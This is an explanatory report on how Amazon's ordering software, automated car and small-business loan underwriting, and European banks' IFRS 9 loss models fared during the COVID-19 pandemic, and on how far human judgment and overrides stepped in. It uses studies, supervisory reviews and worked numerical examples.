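TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, covers the same years from the employees' perspective. Ralf Herbrich, who became Amazon's director of machine learning in 2012, found that textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in volume but failed on the rest of a catalog of 20 million. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with human buyers' decisions. Once the predictions were good enough, the team showed them to vendor managers as advice. In 2015 the program was named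 "Hands off the Wheel", and senior managers set targets for the share of actions that software should take alone.

Overriding the software became harder as the program grew. Employees told Bloomberg, in a 2018 article that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, that a manager could at first easily raise an order if a brand was planning a marketing campaign the algorithm didn't account for. Later, managers had to justify any override, and some changes needed a category manager's approval. Requiring a justification should mostly discourage overrides made without such knowledge, since a manager who knows about a coming campaign has a good reason to give.

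In TheWrap's *What Happened to Amazon’s Employees After AI Automated Their Work*, Herbrich says the vendor managers who stayed went from deciding how many units to buy to finding out which inputs were wrong. When the software kept failing to forecast white socks, a review found 58,000 color categories in the data, many of them misspellings, and standardizing them fixed the problem. Many other vendor managers became product or program managers. A former vendor manager told Kantrowitz that some categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years.

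### What Amazon's managers changed in 2020

Amazon first responded before demand surged, when the coronavirus was closing factories in China. Its algorithms began requesting six to eight weeks' supply of Chinese-made goods instead of two or three, according to Guru Hariharan, a former Amazon employee cited in *When you click to buy on Amazon* (2020), a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Hariharan, whose startup CommerceIQ makes automation tools for brands, had discussed the changes with large suppliers.

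Such a change needs very little human work. In a simplified ordering rule,

order = weekly forecast × weeks of supply − stock on hand

If a product has a forecast of 1,000 units a week and 2,000 units in stock, the software orders 1,000 units when it is set to hold three weeks of supply and 5,000 when it is set to hold seven. A manager can raise that one setting to increase orders for every product it covers, and the software still does all the forecasting. Forecasting by hand would require the manager to replace the weekly forecast for each product separately.

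Amazon also sent some suppliers orders outside its usual automated schedule, which it called "off-cycle orders" in emails. Fahim Naim, a former Amazon inventory manager who advises brands, said these went to clients that sold more than $10 million a year on the site and had listed China as their source. This is the best public evidence that people intervened in Amazon's buying. Somebody decided which suppliers should get extra orders, but the emails don't show whether a person or the software worked out the quantities.

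In mid-March the bottleneck moved to Amazon's own warehouses. Amazon's notice to the independent merchants on its site, *Temporarily prioritizing products coming into our fulfillment centers* (2020), said the warehouses would put household staples, medical supplies and other high-demand goods first. Sellers could not create new shipments of anything else until April 5, and Amazon was taking "a similar approach" with the suppliers it buys from. According to the World Economic Forum's *Amazon warehouses will receive only vital supplies in the U.S. and Europe* (2020), other goods stayed on sale, but they might run out, or sellers might have to ship them to customers themselves.

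The problem Amazon faced can be written, again in simplified form, as choosing a quantity qᵢ of each product i to

maximize Σ wᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ) subject to Σ sᵢ qᵢ ≤ C

Here bᵢ is the expected benefit of stocking that quantity, which depends on the demand forecast, wᵢ is the product's priority, sᵢ is the space one unit takes up, and C is the warehouse's capacity. The March rule in effect cut the priority of everything outside the favored categories to nearly zero, which could reduce Amazon's orders for products such as phone cases even if their demand forecasts didn't fall. In Cleveland Research's *Amazon Food and Consumables Sales Surging* (2020), a survey of 68 suppliers on March 18, more than 60% of those selling nonessential goods reported a dramatic drop in Amazon's orders that week.

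Changing a priority is quick but crude. A category rule treats a toy that will sell tomorrow the same as one that will sit in the warehouse until Christmas. It also leaves the forecasts uncorrected. If Amazon's forecast for hand sanitizer was half of true demand, seven weeks' supply would last three and a half. Sellers replying to the March notice complained that they had no warning, and one already had three products at sea. By early April, Amazon was "selectively" letting more goods back in, a spokesperson told The Markup (2020).

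Amazon also tried to reduce demand. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Trying to Get Shoppers to Buy Less* lists what the company removed from its site, including homepage recommendations and suggestions of products often bought together. Amazon paused these features because they encourage people to buy more, not because the recommendations had failed. Amazon also formed a "speed team" of senior executives to work out how to return to normal selection and delivery times, according to the Bangkok Post's *Amazon Retools With Unusual Goal*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal.

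These hurried changes had side effects. Amazon told Gizmodo that some of its adjustments had caused an error in how its store chose which sellers' offers to feature. An existing rule that kept running also caused problems. ProPublica found that when the snack company Rise Bar ran out of stock on Amazon for a week in March, the site's algorithm moved its products down the search results and removed its ads, a penalty meant to discourage careless sellers. Rise Bar's weekly sales on Amazon fell by 25%, and its owner began sending Amazon most of his stock, leaving less of the scarce food for other retailers.

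### From eight weeks a year to all year

Over the following months, Amazon's scientists automated more of this work. The company already had a tool, Adaptive Capacity Control, that helped it decide what to stock when warehouse space was tight, as before Black Friday. In Amazon Science's *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic*, the scientist Yan Xia says its use grew from perhaps two countries for eight weeks a year to about a dozen countries all year.

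The tool had to become faster, so the team changed it to update its settings from earlier results instead of starting from scratch on each run. They also began simulating less than 5% of the inventory and using that sample to predict how the rest would respond. Other changes let the software put urgently needed items, such as baby food, ahead of those that could wait, such as a camera lens. A person still has to decide that baby food matters more, but the software can then apply that preference product by product, which the March rule could not do.

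The scientists also added an attention mechanism to the forecasting model. This technique, which comes from language processing, lets a model give more weight to the earlier periods most relevant to the one it is forecasting. Amazon says accuracy improved substantially but again gives no figures. The technique would have helped little in March 2020, which resembled nothing in the data, and would probably have helped more in later waves.

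Amazon limited how much independent sellers could restock. Sellers choose their own products, prices and quantities, so Amazon couldn't manage its warehouses by changing its own orders alone. A restocking limit caps the space a seller takes up and lets the seller decide how to use it. Amazon scientist Garrett van Ryzin later conceded in Amazon Science's *The science behind the new FBA capacity management system* that Amazon can understand only so much about sellers' plans, and that relying only on its own predictions is "fundamentally limiting."

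### Could Amazon have gone back to buying by hand?

Amazon almost certainly could not have gone back to manual ordering for its whole catalog. Reviewing 20 million products for one minute each would take about 8,300 people a full 40-hour week, and they would then have to start again. Deepak Bhatia, who runs Amazon's supply-chain technology group, says the teams managing inventory had only an "illusion of control" even in 2011. By 2020 at least some categories also had fewer vendor managers, and those who remained may have been out of practice after years of checking inputs instead of placing orders.

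Amazon's managers also describe the software as indispensable. In Northwestern Engineering's *How Amazon Moved Faster Than Ever During the Pandemic* (2021), Alicia Boler Davis, then the vice president in charge of Amazon's warehouses worldwide, says she couldn't imagine the pandemic without machine learning because so many variables were changing. She credits the models with giving Amazon "different scenarios" to plan with. Her account is plausible, but she doesn't say how accurate the forecasts were. The claim that Amazon's predictions stopped being valid also comes from outside the company, in a Gizmodo article that relies on technology consultants and an IBM researcher.

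The inference is weaker for a small part of the catalog. Amazon needed to order a limited range of staples correctly, and a few hundred experienced buyers could have covered several thousand products. The off-cycle orders suggest that staff still had the tools and authority to buy outside the automated schedule. Independent merchants, who accounted for about 60% of Amazon's sales, were already deciding for themselves what to stock, many of them presumably by hand. In that sense Amazon had a large human fallback outside the company, although in March it stopped accepting most of those merchants' new shipments at its warehouses.

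In response to worries about lost staff, Amazon (2020) says that Hands off the Wheel was meant to automate tasks so that the company could move employees to building new products instead of dismissing them. If so, some former buyers were still at the company when the pandemic began and could in principle have returned to their old work. But Bloomberg reported a rare round of layoffs in 2018, and more recent job cuts make Amazon's reassurance less convincing. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon was cutting corporate jobs as it invested in generative AI, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected to need fewer people for some existing jobs as AI took on more planning and forecasting.

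Manual buying also probably wouldn't have solved Amazon's main problem, which was a shortage of warehouse space and workers. Even human buyers with perfect forecasts would have competed for the same space. They could have helped most in February and early March, by ordering more staples before the rush. One seller replying to the March notice said people in the trade had seen it coming for weeks.

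Amazon has not published its forecast errors for that spring, how many orders its staff changed, or how many vendor managers it still employed. There is also no public sign that it tried manual buying in even one category, which would have been the most direct test of whether its staff could still do it.

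## Consumer and small-business lenders: automated and manual loan decisions compared

Throughout the pandemic, some American lenders approved part of their car loans by software and the rest by hand, and they had to disclose which were which. Outsiders can therefore compare the decisions of software and people on these loans, which they can't do for Amazon's orders.

### From application to decision

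Most American car buyers apply for a loan at the dealership, and the dealer forwards the application to several lenders. Sarah Khoei's *When Models Fail* (2025) describes how lenders process these applications. The lender obtains a credit report and a FICO score, the most widely used American credit score, and adds a score of its own. Software combines these with data such as the loan amount relative to the car's value and the monthly payment relative to the applicant's income. It then approves the application, rejects it or refers it to a credit analyst. Analysts review applications that fall outside the rules for automatic approval or have missing or contradictory data. They can call the dealer, ask for documents or require a bigger down payment.

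The approval cutoff depends on what the lender stands to gain and lose. Suppose it earns $1,500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $13,500 on one that defaults. If p is the chance of default, the expected profit is

(1 − p) × 1,500 − p × 13,500

which is positive as long as p is below 10%. If the model puts a waiter's chance of default at 4%, the lender expects to earn $900 and approves the loan. If the restaurant is about to close and the true chance is 15%, the lender should expect to lose $750.

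### What credit reports missed

By the end of April 2020, 14.7% of American workers were unemployed, but credit reports barely showed it. Lenders send payment records to the credit bureaus in batches, so a payment due on March 30 would not appear as 30 days late before May, according to FinRegLab's *Disaster-Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020).

Payment deferrals hid even more. Under the CARES Act, the relief law passed in March, a lender that let a borrower postpone payments had to keep reporting the account's earlier status. Someone who was up to date in February and paid nothing in April under such an agreement was still reported as up to date. By late April, about 7.5% of car loans were in deferral, and at some lenders as many as 25%. A single account more than 30 days late can lower a credit score by 40 to 100 points, so the rule protected many people from harm they had not caused,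 but it also made the score less informative. Lenders could attach a code to show the deferral, but they did so inconsistently.

An analyst had the same credit report as the software, but also knew about the lockdown and could ask where the applicant worked.

### How the auto-loan study works

It would be misleading simply to compare default rates on automated and manual loans, because lenders leave the easy cases to the software. Khoei instead uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed. In its basic form,

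default = α + γ × Automated + β × (Automated × After) + controls

Default is 1 if the borrower defaults within a set period and 0 otherwise. Automated is 1 if software approved the loan, and After is 1 if the lender made it after the pandemic began. The controls allow for the lender, state, vehicle and borrower's income in each quarter, which also removes anything that affected all loans alike. That leaves γ as the gap between automated and manual loans before the pandemic and β as the change in that gap. In an invented example:

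| Default rate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated loans | 3.0% | 2.5% | −0.5 points |
| Manual loans | 4.0% | 2.0% | −2.0 points |

Here γ is −1.0 percentage points and β is −0.5 − (−2.0) = +1.5 points. Automated loans did worse relative to manual ones, even though both defaulted less than before. Attributing the 1.5 points to the pandemic requires assuming that the two default rates would otherwise have moved in parallel.

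That assumption fails if a lender starts sending different applicants to its analysts. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of software jumps. At Nissan's finance company, the share of automated approvals rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rises by 20 points at 660 and by 24 at 700. A borrower with a score of 721 is about as risky as one with 719, but is more likely to be approved without human review. Khoei compares loans within 20 score points of these cutoffs and divides any jump in defaults by the jump in automation.

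Her data come from the monthly reports that lenders must file when they sell bonds backed by car loans. They cover nearly 4.5 million new-car loans made between January 2018 and December 2022, 84% of which were decided automatically. The data include 179,968 Nissan and Volkswagen loans near a cutoff.

### What it found

Before the pandemic, Khoei found no clear difference between automated and manual loans near the cutoffs. Afterwards, the automated loans had higher default rates, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months. The 12-month result is only weakly significant.

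These effects are very large for a sample in which only 2.7% of borrowers defaulted within 36 months. They apply only to the few loans whose handling depended on the cutoff. After the pandemic began, crossing a cutoff raised the chance of an automated decision by just 5.6 points, once Khoei allows for the gradual rise of automation with the score. The 14.3 points therefore correspond to a gap of about 0.8 points (0.056 × 14.3) between borrowers just above and just below a cutoff. Dividing that gap by 0.056 to get the estimate also magnifies the noise. Her standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 2.5 to 26 points, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

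Khoei checked that the gap was not already widening before March 2020 and that borrowers' incomes did not jump at the cutoffs. The gap narrowed again in the third year of the pandemic, which she attributes to lenders updating their models with new repayment data. That timing would fit how slowly credit models are retrained, since lenders must wait a long time to see whether borrowers repay.

An earlier version of the paper, the July draft of *When Models Fail* (2025), puts the 36-month effect at about 6.3 points, based on 13,924 loans that the same two lenders made between January 2019 and September 2020. It also includes a difference-in-differences comparison, without the cutoffs, of 312,410 loans from lenders that used both automated and manual decisions. In that comparison, automated loans were about 0.5 points less likely to default before the pandemic and lost about 0.4 points of this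 advantage afterwards, which left them still slightly less likely to default than manual loans. This estimate covers a much wider range of borrowers, but it may be biased because lenders chose which loans to automate. Both versions find that automated loans got worse relative to manual ones, but they leave open whether the analysts were actually better.

Khoei also compared lenders that automate everything, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, with lenders that use both methods, such as Toyota and Honda. Defaults at the fully automated lenders rose relative to the others by 1.2 points within 12 months and 1.9 points within 24. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, before the pandemic, only 0.4% of borrowers at fully automated lenders defaulted within 12 months, against 2.5% at the mixed lenders. If government aid had then halved both rates, the first would have fallen by 0.2 points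 and the second by 1.25, producing a relative rise of 1.05 points at the fully automated lenders without any model getting worse. The same calculation for 24 months gives a relative rise of 1.95 points. Defaults did fall by more than half across the whole sample, judging by Khoei's averages. She controls for credit score and income in each quarter, which should remove some of this problem, but it is hard to know how much.

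### Did different borrowers go to the analysts?

If lenders began sending safer applicants to analysts after March 2020, manual loans would have done better even if the analysts had no special insight. Khoei tested for this near the cutoffs and found no significant change in borrowers' incomes, in how many had a co-borrower, or in how often lenders verified income and employment. But the test is imprecise, with a 95% range for income that runs from a fall of over 40% in automated borrowers' earnings relative to manual borrowers' to a rise of about the same size. The measures also don't show whether a borrower worked in, say, a hotel or a hospital, which arguably mattered most that spring.

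It is also unclear whether lenders moved work to people. Khoei reports that lenders using both methods shifted 2.6% of their loans to manual review, and she attributes the small shift to staff shortages and the time it takes to train an underwriter. However, the estimate as labeled compares fully automated lenders with mixed ones. The fully automated lenders stayed at 100% automation throughout, so a negative estimate would mean that the mixed lenders automated slightly more. In Khoei's sample averages, automation also appears to have risen at Nissan and Volkswagen, where software approved about 28% of loans near the cutoffs before the pandemic and, by implication, about 41% afterwards. If automation did rise, the mix of applicants left for the analysts may well have changed too.

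Lenders did not return to manual underwriting on a large scale. Limited staffing plausibly explains this for lenders that had some analysts, while fully automated lenders had no one to review applications.

### Better decisions or stricter ones?

Khoei's explanation is that analysts used current information and soft information, meaning knowledge that does not fit into a data field. They could discount credit scores that deferrals had kept high and expect layoffs in industries hit by lockdowns. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes this plausible. It studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI model's recommendation, and found that the officers added more profit when they used more soft information.

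But Khoei has no record of what the car lenders' analysts looked at, so she infers it from the terms of the loans. After the pandemic began, manual loans became smaller than automated ones and covered a lower share of the car's value. In the July draft, these terms did not change significantly. A bigger down payment makes almost any borrower less likely to default, so telling every analyst to lend less could have produced the same result. Automated loans also became more expensive relative to manual ones, and Khoei accepts that higher interest rates may explain part of the extra defaults.

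A lower default rate also doesn't always mean better decisions. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants for car loans, and it earns $1,500 on each repaid loan and loses $13,500 on each default. If software approves 90 applicants and 4 default, the lender makes $75,000. If a cautious analyst approves 50 and 1 defaults, it makes $60,000. The analyst's default rate is less than half the software's, but the lender earns less and 40 more people go without a loan. Khoei's data contain only loans that lenders made, so she can't see whom the analysts turned away, and she doesn't estimate profits.

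The study's results can't show whether the analysts were merely stricter than the software or were picking out borrowers who were about to lose their jobs. The answer greatly affects how many underwriters a lender should keep. If the analysts were merely stricter, a lender could have gotten much of the benefit by tightening the software's rules, which takes far less labor than manual review. But no change to a cutoff would have matched analysts who could identify the borrowers about to lose their jobs.

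### The record in normal times

In calmer conditions, automated underwriting has performed better than human underwriting. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human underwriting with full automation in a randomized experiment. According to Khoei's summary, automated car loans were more profitable and defaulted less, mostly because the software did better with low-score borrowers. Morse, in *AI Innovation for Credit Frontiers of Benefits and Red Flags*, quotes 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates from automated underwriting.

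Keeping manual underwriting as insurance may therefore cost a lender money every ordinary year. The choice is especially difficult for low-score borrowers, because automation helped most with them in the experiment, but Khoei also found the biggest relative rise in defaults among them at fully automated lenders. Jansen and colleagues warned that complete automation risks losing human expertise.

Some credit models remained useful during the pandemic. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, in *Did fintech loans default more during the Covid-19 pandemic?*, examined unsecured personal loans, including some from the pandemic period, and found that a lender's AI-based ratings could still separate borrowers by risk. A model can misjudge how many borrowers will default and still rank them in roughly the right order. In that case, changing the approval cutoff would help the lender more than having underwriters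 review applications.

### Higher minimums and manual review elsewhere

Most lenders responded by lending less. American lenders' offers of credit to new customers began to shrink rapidly in mid-March, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *How Has the COVID-19 Pandemic Affected the Supply of Consumer Credit?* (2020), while existing customers got fee waivers and other help.

JPMorgan Chase's new mortgage rules required a minimum credit score of 700 and a 20% down payment. The down payment protects the bank whoever the borrower is, because the bank can recover more of its money by selling the house. The minimum score helps only if scores still separate good risks from bad, and deferrals had made scores less reliable. It also treats a nurse and a flight attendant with the same score alike. One analytics executive told MIT Sloan Management Review that customers with scores of 800 and over were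 fine and "everyone else is suffering", which suggests that even 700 might have been too low for some kinds of lending.

British personal lenders fell back on people more clearly. In early April 2020 the loan-comparison company Monevo reported, in FF News' *The impact of COVID-19 on the personal loan market*, that lenders had paused lending completely or had tightened their criteria and relied much more on manual underwriting. Some excluded or restricted the self-employed and people in sectors such as travel, while others lent only to key workers, whose jobs the government considered vital. These rules used information that a credit score lacks, and a lender could apply them without judging each applicant's prospects.

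Demand for personal loans had also fallen by 30 to 40%, which must have made manual review easier. If a lender's staff could review 20% of applications in a normal month, the same staff could review about 31% after a 35% drop. Monevo gave no figures on how the manually approved loans turned out, so we know that British lenders could fall back on manual review, but not whether it worked.

### Why online small-business lenders stopped

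Online lenders to small businesses pulled back most sharply. *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021) uses records from a platform that passes each application to several online lenders. Applications in March 2020 were more than double those of March 2019, and applicants' average credit score was higher, at 671 compared with 652. Yet the chance of getting an offer fell from 48% to 14% during March 2020. Lenders typically still answered within a day, so the volume of applications had not overwhelmed them.

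In the 2022 revision of their paper, Ben-David and colleagues attribute much of the halt to lost funding, so the halt alone doesn't show that lenders had switched off failing models. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow from banks and investors against the loans they have already made, often on terms that cut off new money if too many borrowers fall behind. Once shops and restaurants closed and missed their payments, a lender could run out of money to lend, even to applicants it considered safe.

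Several patterns fit this explanation. Offers fell about as steeply for strong applicants as for weak ones, and interest rates hardly moved until the last week of March, whereas a lender worried about risk should raise its rates and turn away the weakest applicants first. Many lenders carried on almost normally and then stopped lending within days. Those that specialized in risky borrowers, and so probably had the most missed payments, generally stopped first. The most persuasive test compares different lenders' answers to the same application. In January and February, the lenders with riskier customers were more likely to make an offer, but after March 12 this difference disappeared.

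Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz later shifted their emphasis. In *Models behaving badly* (2025), they argue that the lenders kept using their existing models until they recognized that these no longer worked, and then stopped lending. A sudden stop fits that account too. They had already conceded in the 2022 version that a lender that loses faith in its model looks the same in the data as one that has run out of money.

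Company statements support both explanations. The president of Kabbage, a large online lender, said the company was liable for losses on loans it had sold to investors, and that the borrowers now had no revenue. At its competitor OnDeck, the share of loans not being paid rose from 7.6% to 22% in three months. OnDeck's finance chief called funding the "top priority", but the company also tightened its underwriting because it considered the new applicants riskier. A wave of missed payments can both reduce a lender's funding and cast doubt on its model. A halt in lending is therefore not by itself evidence that a model failed, and the platform's records of applications and offers can't show how accurate the models were.

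The 2025 paper notes that banks kept lending and could draw on what they knew about their customers. On another loan platform, cited in the earlier version, small banks approved 39% of applications in March 2020, down from 49% a year before, while the rate at alternative lenders fell from 57% to 30%. The rate at large banks fell from 27% to 15%, almost as large a proportional drop as at alternative lenders. Small banks rely most on personal knowledge of borrowers, so their smaller drop fits the view that human judgment helped. But they also had deposits to lend, which the online lenders did not.

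## Bank loss provisions: staff adjustments on top of the models

Banks also used models to estimate how much they would lose on loans they had already made. In 2020, their staff added to these estimates. Many banks publish how much they added, so outsiders can measure the override, which they can rarely do elsewhere.

### How a bank estimates its losses

A bank knows that some borrowers will not repay, so it deducts the expected losses from its profits in advance. The amount it deducts in a year is its loss charge, and the total it has set aside so far is its loss allowance. The basic formula is

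expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

Suppose a bank has lent £10 million to hotels. Its model estimates a 2% chance of default over the next year, and if the hotels default, the bank would lose 40% of the debt after selling the buildings. The expected loss is 2% × 40% × £10 million = £80,000. If staff judge that the chance is really 3%, the expected loss is £120,000, so they add an overlay of £40,000, a third of the new total.

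Banks have estimated losses this way since 2018, when the accounting standard IFRS 9 took effect. Under the previous standard, they recorded a loss only when they had objective evidence of it (*The Value Relevance of Overlays*, Amaral, 2023). When the pandemic began, the models had been in use for about two years and had not been used in a recession.

Many of the models banks use to set loss provisions are conventional statistical models, not machine learning models, and relate defaults to a few economic variables. But like machine learning models, they depend on past data, and according to the Bank of England, the pandemic forced banks to recalibrate them too.

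### What went wrong in 2020

Suppose that in the bank's past data, each 1% fall in national output came with a rise of 0.2 percentage points in hotels' chance of default. If output falls by 10%, the model raises that chance from 2% to 4% and the expected loss from £80,000 to £160,000. In 2020 this estimate was doubtful. The past data probably contained no fall that large, so the model was extrapolating, and government aid and payment deferrals had broken the old link between output and defaults.

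State support might only have delayed the defaults, so staff shouldn't necessarily have cut the estimate. The model also makes the opposite mistake when output rebounds, lowering the estimated chance of default perhaps just as the support is about to end. And a model driven by national output doesn't distinguish hotels from supermarkets, though lockdowns affected them very differently.

Human judgment also affects the model's output, because IFRS 9 requires banks to consider a range of possible outcomes, and people choose the scenarios and their weights. Suppose the hotels' chance of default is 2% in the central scenario and 5% in a severe one. With weights of 70% and 30%, the average is 2.9% and the expected loss is £116,000. If staff change the weights to 80% and 20%, the expected loss falls to £104,000, and no overlay appears in the accounts.

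The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that monitors how banks apply the IFRS 9 accounting standard, listed practices that worried it in *Main takeaways from the IFRS 9 monitoring report* (2022). Some banks had smoothed their forecasts of economic output, some still relied on forecasts from before the pandemic, and some had changed their scenarios or the weights given to them in ways that reduced the effect of the worst case.

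### How large the overlays were

The pandemic pushed the models outside their "ordinary working hypothesis", according to the EBA (2021), so banks used overlays more. Some banks adjusted a single input, such as the probability of default, while others added an amount directly to the total expected loss.

The adjustments were not always large enough to make up for a model that reacted slowly. The banks whose estimated default probabilities rose least used COVID-19 overlays, but in many cases these came to less than 10% of expected losses, and the EBA questioned whether that was enough. In the hotel example, an overlay making up 10% of the total allowance would raise it from £80,000 to about £89,000, well short of the £120,000 needed if the true risk were 3%.

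*Financial reporting of European banks in the context of Covid-19* (2021), by the accounting firm Mazars, covers the published reports of 26 large banking groups. In 2020 the change in overlays averaged 27% of the loss charge before overlays. For every £100 million that a typical bank would have deducted from profit based on its models, staff changed the result by about £27 million. This average doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, but by the middle of 2021 overlays had increased the total allowance at all 18 banks that gave amounts. Overlays made up between 1% and 36% of the allowance at these banks.

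In the first half of 2021, staff adjustments and models moved provisions in different directions. The average loss charge was 86% lower than a year earlier, and nine of the 26 banks released more than they set aside, so their provisions added to profit. Yet 11 of the 18 banks increased their overlays. Their common reasons included defaults delayed by support programs, industries that remained vulnerable, and risks the models left out. Other banks released part of their overlays because conditions were back within the range their models had been built for.

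In that half-year, overlays averaged 54% of the charge or release before overlays, twice the 2020 figure, mostly because the charges had shrunk. If a bank's charge before overlays falls from £100 million to £14 million, an overlay change of only £7.6 million equals 54% of it.

Staff could do this work because there was little of it. A lender that returns to manual underwriting needs someone to read every application, but a bank can adjust its provision for all its hotel loans with one calculation, and it has weeks to do so. Supervisors later asked each of about 50 banks for details of its ten most significant adjustments. A small team can manage ten adjustments a quarter if its members understand both the model and the borrowers.

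### From COVID-19 to energy prices and interest rates

The overlays outlasted the pandemic. Mazars (Forvis Mazars since 2024) has repeated its study every year, and its figures show a slow decline. In the table, coverage is the average loss allowance as a percentage of loans.

| End of year | Overlays as share of loss allowance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15% | 1.83% |
| 2021 | 16% | 1.53% |
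| 2022 | 14% | 1.40% |
| 2023 | 12% | 1.36% |
| 2024 | 10% | 1.26% |

The coverage figures come from Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2025). Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of overlays as a share of loans, which fell from about 0.27% in 2020 to about 0.13% in 2024. By the end of 2025, overlays' share of allowances had fallen to 9%, according to Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026).

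The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, saw no such decline at the 51 banks it reviewed between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023. Its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) found that overlays made up roughly a quarter of these banks' provisions on performing loans, meaning loans not yet in serious trouble.

The levels are easier to reconcile than the trends. Mazars divides overlays by the allowance for all loans, and in 2020 and 2021 about 65% of that allowance was for loans already in serious trouble. If all overlays were on the other 35% and made up a quarter of it, they would be about 9% of the total, not far from Mazars's 12% for 2023. The trends may differ partly because the Mazars sample includes British banks, which have been cutting their overlays and which the ECB doesn't supervise. Mazars also gives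 every bank equal weight, regardless of size.

The reasons for the overlays also changed. Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks: the future of PMAs and ECL overlays* describes how the war in Ukraine, the energy crisis and then inflation and higher interest rates gave banks new reasons to keep adjusting. (PMAs are post-model adjustments, another name for overlays.) The share of banks in the ECB review that provided for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% to 55% within a year. Some of these overlays surely reflect new risks. But a bank that releases £50 million set aside for COVID-19 and adds £50 million for energy prices reports the same total as one that merely relabels its COVID-19 overlay.

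Total overlays can also fall without provisions falling, because banks have gradually built some old overlays into their models. The consultancy d-fine found in *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) that some European banks still held adjustments at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak.

### Who approves an overlay, and when it must end

IFRS 9 does not define an overlay, so it doesn't specify who must approve one or when it expires. The standard requires banks to use all "reasonable and supportable information" but does not require them to use a model. Supervisors have had to work out how this requirement applies to amounts that staff add by hand.

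The ECB wants each bank to have a regular process for identifying new risks and deciding which overlays to record. The bank should specify who is responsible for what and when to escalate a decision, and involve its finance and business departments as well as its risk department. The ECB also wants the bank to base the size of each overlay on a sound method, such as simulating how higher interest rates would affect particular borrowers, and to treat different risks separately instead of covering them all with one "umbrella" overlay.

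Many banks still fell short of this in the 2024 review. About 65% had an adequate process for identifying risks and choosing overlays. But 44% described no clear division of tasks and gave the finance and business departments little or no role, so the risk department decided with few checks. A third relied too heavily on purely subjective judgment. The ECB rated governance as satisfactory at only 30 banks.

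The ECB worries that risk departments trust statistical models too much and overlook whatever the models can't measure. It points out that accountants "have dealt with risks that cannot be modelled statistically for centuries". So many banks already employed people with some of the skills needed to fall back on human judgment, but didn't involve them.

Supervisors also object when a bank adds an overlay to its total provision without reconsidering the individual loans. Under IFRS 9, the provision for a Stage 1 loan covers expected losses from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to Stage 2, and the provision must cover expected losses over the loan's whole life. Suppose the £10 million of hotel loans has five years to run and a 3% chance of default each year. The chance of default at some point is 1 − 0.97⁵,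 or about 14%, so the expected lifetime loss is about £565,000, ignoring repayments and discounting. A bank that adds its £40,000 overlay but leaves the loans in Stage 1 sets aside only £120,000.

This gives banks a reason to prefer the overlay. In the ECB review, only 49% of banks let their adjustments at least partly affect the staging of loans, up from 43% a year earlier. The banks that didn't held lower provisions relative to their loans. The ECB accepts that banks have "natural incentives" not to improve their accounting, since better information usually means larger provisions.

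The EBA and the ECB differ somewhat on when overlays should end. Amaral reports the EBA's view that overlays should be temporary and that banks should build the missing risks into their models. The ECB expects most banks to lack the data to do this for the foreseeable future. It prefers an overlay to forcing a new risk into a model with too little data, and it considers ignoring the risk the worst option. By 2023, the EBA had conceded that overlays were becoming an integral part of the system and was asking banks to reduce the judgment involved in setting them (EBA, 2023).

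Neither position gives a date. A bank could set its own condition when it creates the overlay, for example that it will release the money if defaults stay normal for a year after state support ends. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes IFRS 9, has planned work on what banks must disclose. Investors and others told the board they would like to see the size of each bank's overlays, the reasons for them and the plans for unwinding them. The project had medium priority and no deadline when Forvis Mazars described it.

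### Informed judgment or smoother profits?

A bank that wants steady profits can set aside too much in a good year and release the excess in a bad one. Suppose it earns £100 million before its loss charge in the first year and £60 million in the second, and honestly expects to lose £20 million each year. It should report profits of £80 million and £40 million. If it adds a £15 million overlay in the first year and releases it in the second, it reports £65 million and £55 million and looks less risky. Overlays suit this purpose because outsiders can't easily check them.

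The best evidence that banks use overlays to manage earnings is in the ECB's review. Across 51 banks at the end of 2023, those with higher profits before provisions also had higher provisions from overlays, but not higher provisions from the models. If profitable banks were just making riskier loans, their model provisions would probably be higher too. The ECB concluded that overlays are a potential tool for managing earnings as well as a way to forecast losses.

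Higher interest rates could be an innocent explanation, though, because they increased many banks' income in 2023 and also made it harder for borrowers to repay. Banks told the ECB that their models often left interest rates out, which was one reason they used overlays for commercial property loans. The banks that gained most from higher rates might therefore have needed the largest overlays. Comparing banks at a single date can't rule this out. Following the same banks over several years would be more convincing, because it would show whether they released overlays whenever profits fell.

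Other studies find smoothing in total provisions but don't separate out the overlays. Allini, Meucci and colleagues (2024), in *What drives discretionary loan loss provisions*, studied 5,147 European banks from 2018 to 2021 and found that banks used provisions to manage their earnings, especially listed banks and those that keep the loans they make instead of selling them. *Expected credit losses and managerial discretion*, which covers 403 EU banks, found more smoothing under the new standard than under the old one.

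Banks can also use discretion before the model runs, when they rate borrowers. *Limitations of implementing an expected credit loss model* used German loan records to compare how different banks rated the same borrower. Around a threshold where a better rating meant a smaller provision, banks that had to adopt IFRS 9 gave better ratings than banks that didn't. Banning overlays would not remove this discretion, and might encourage more of it.

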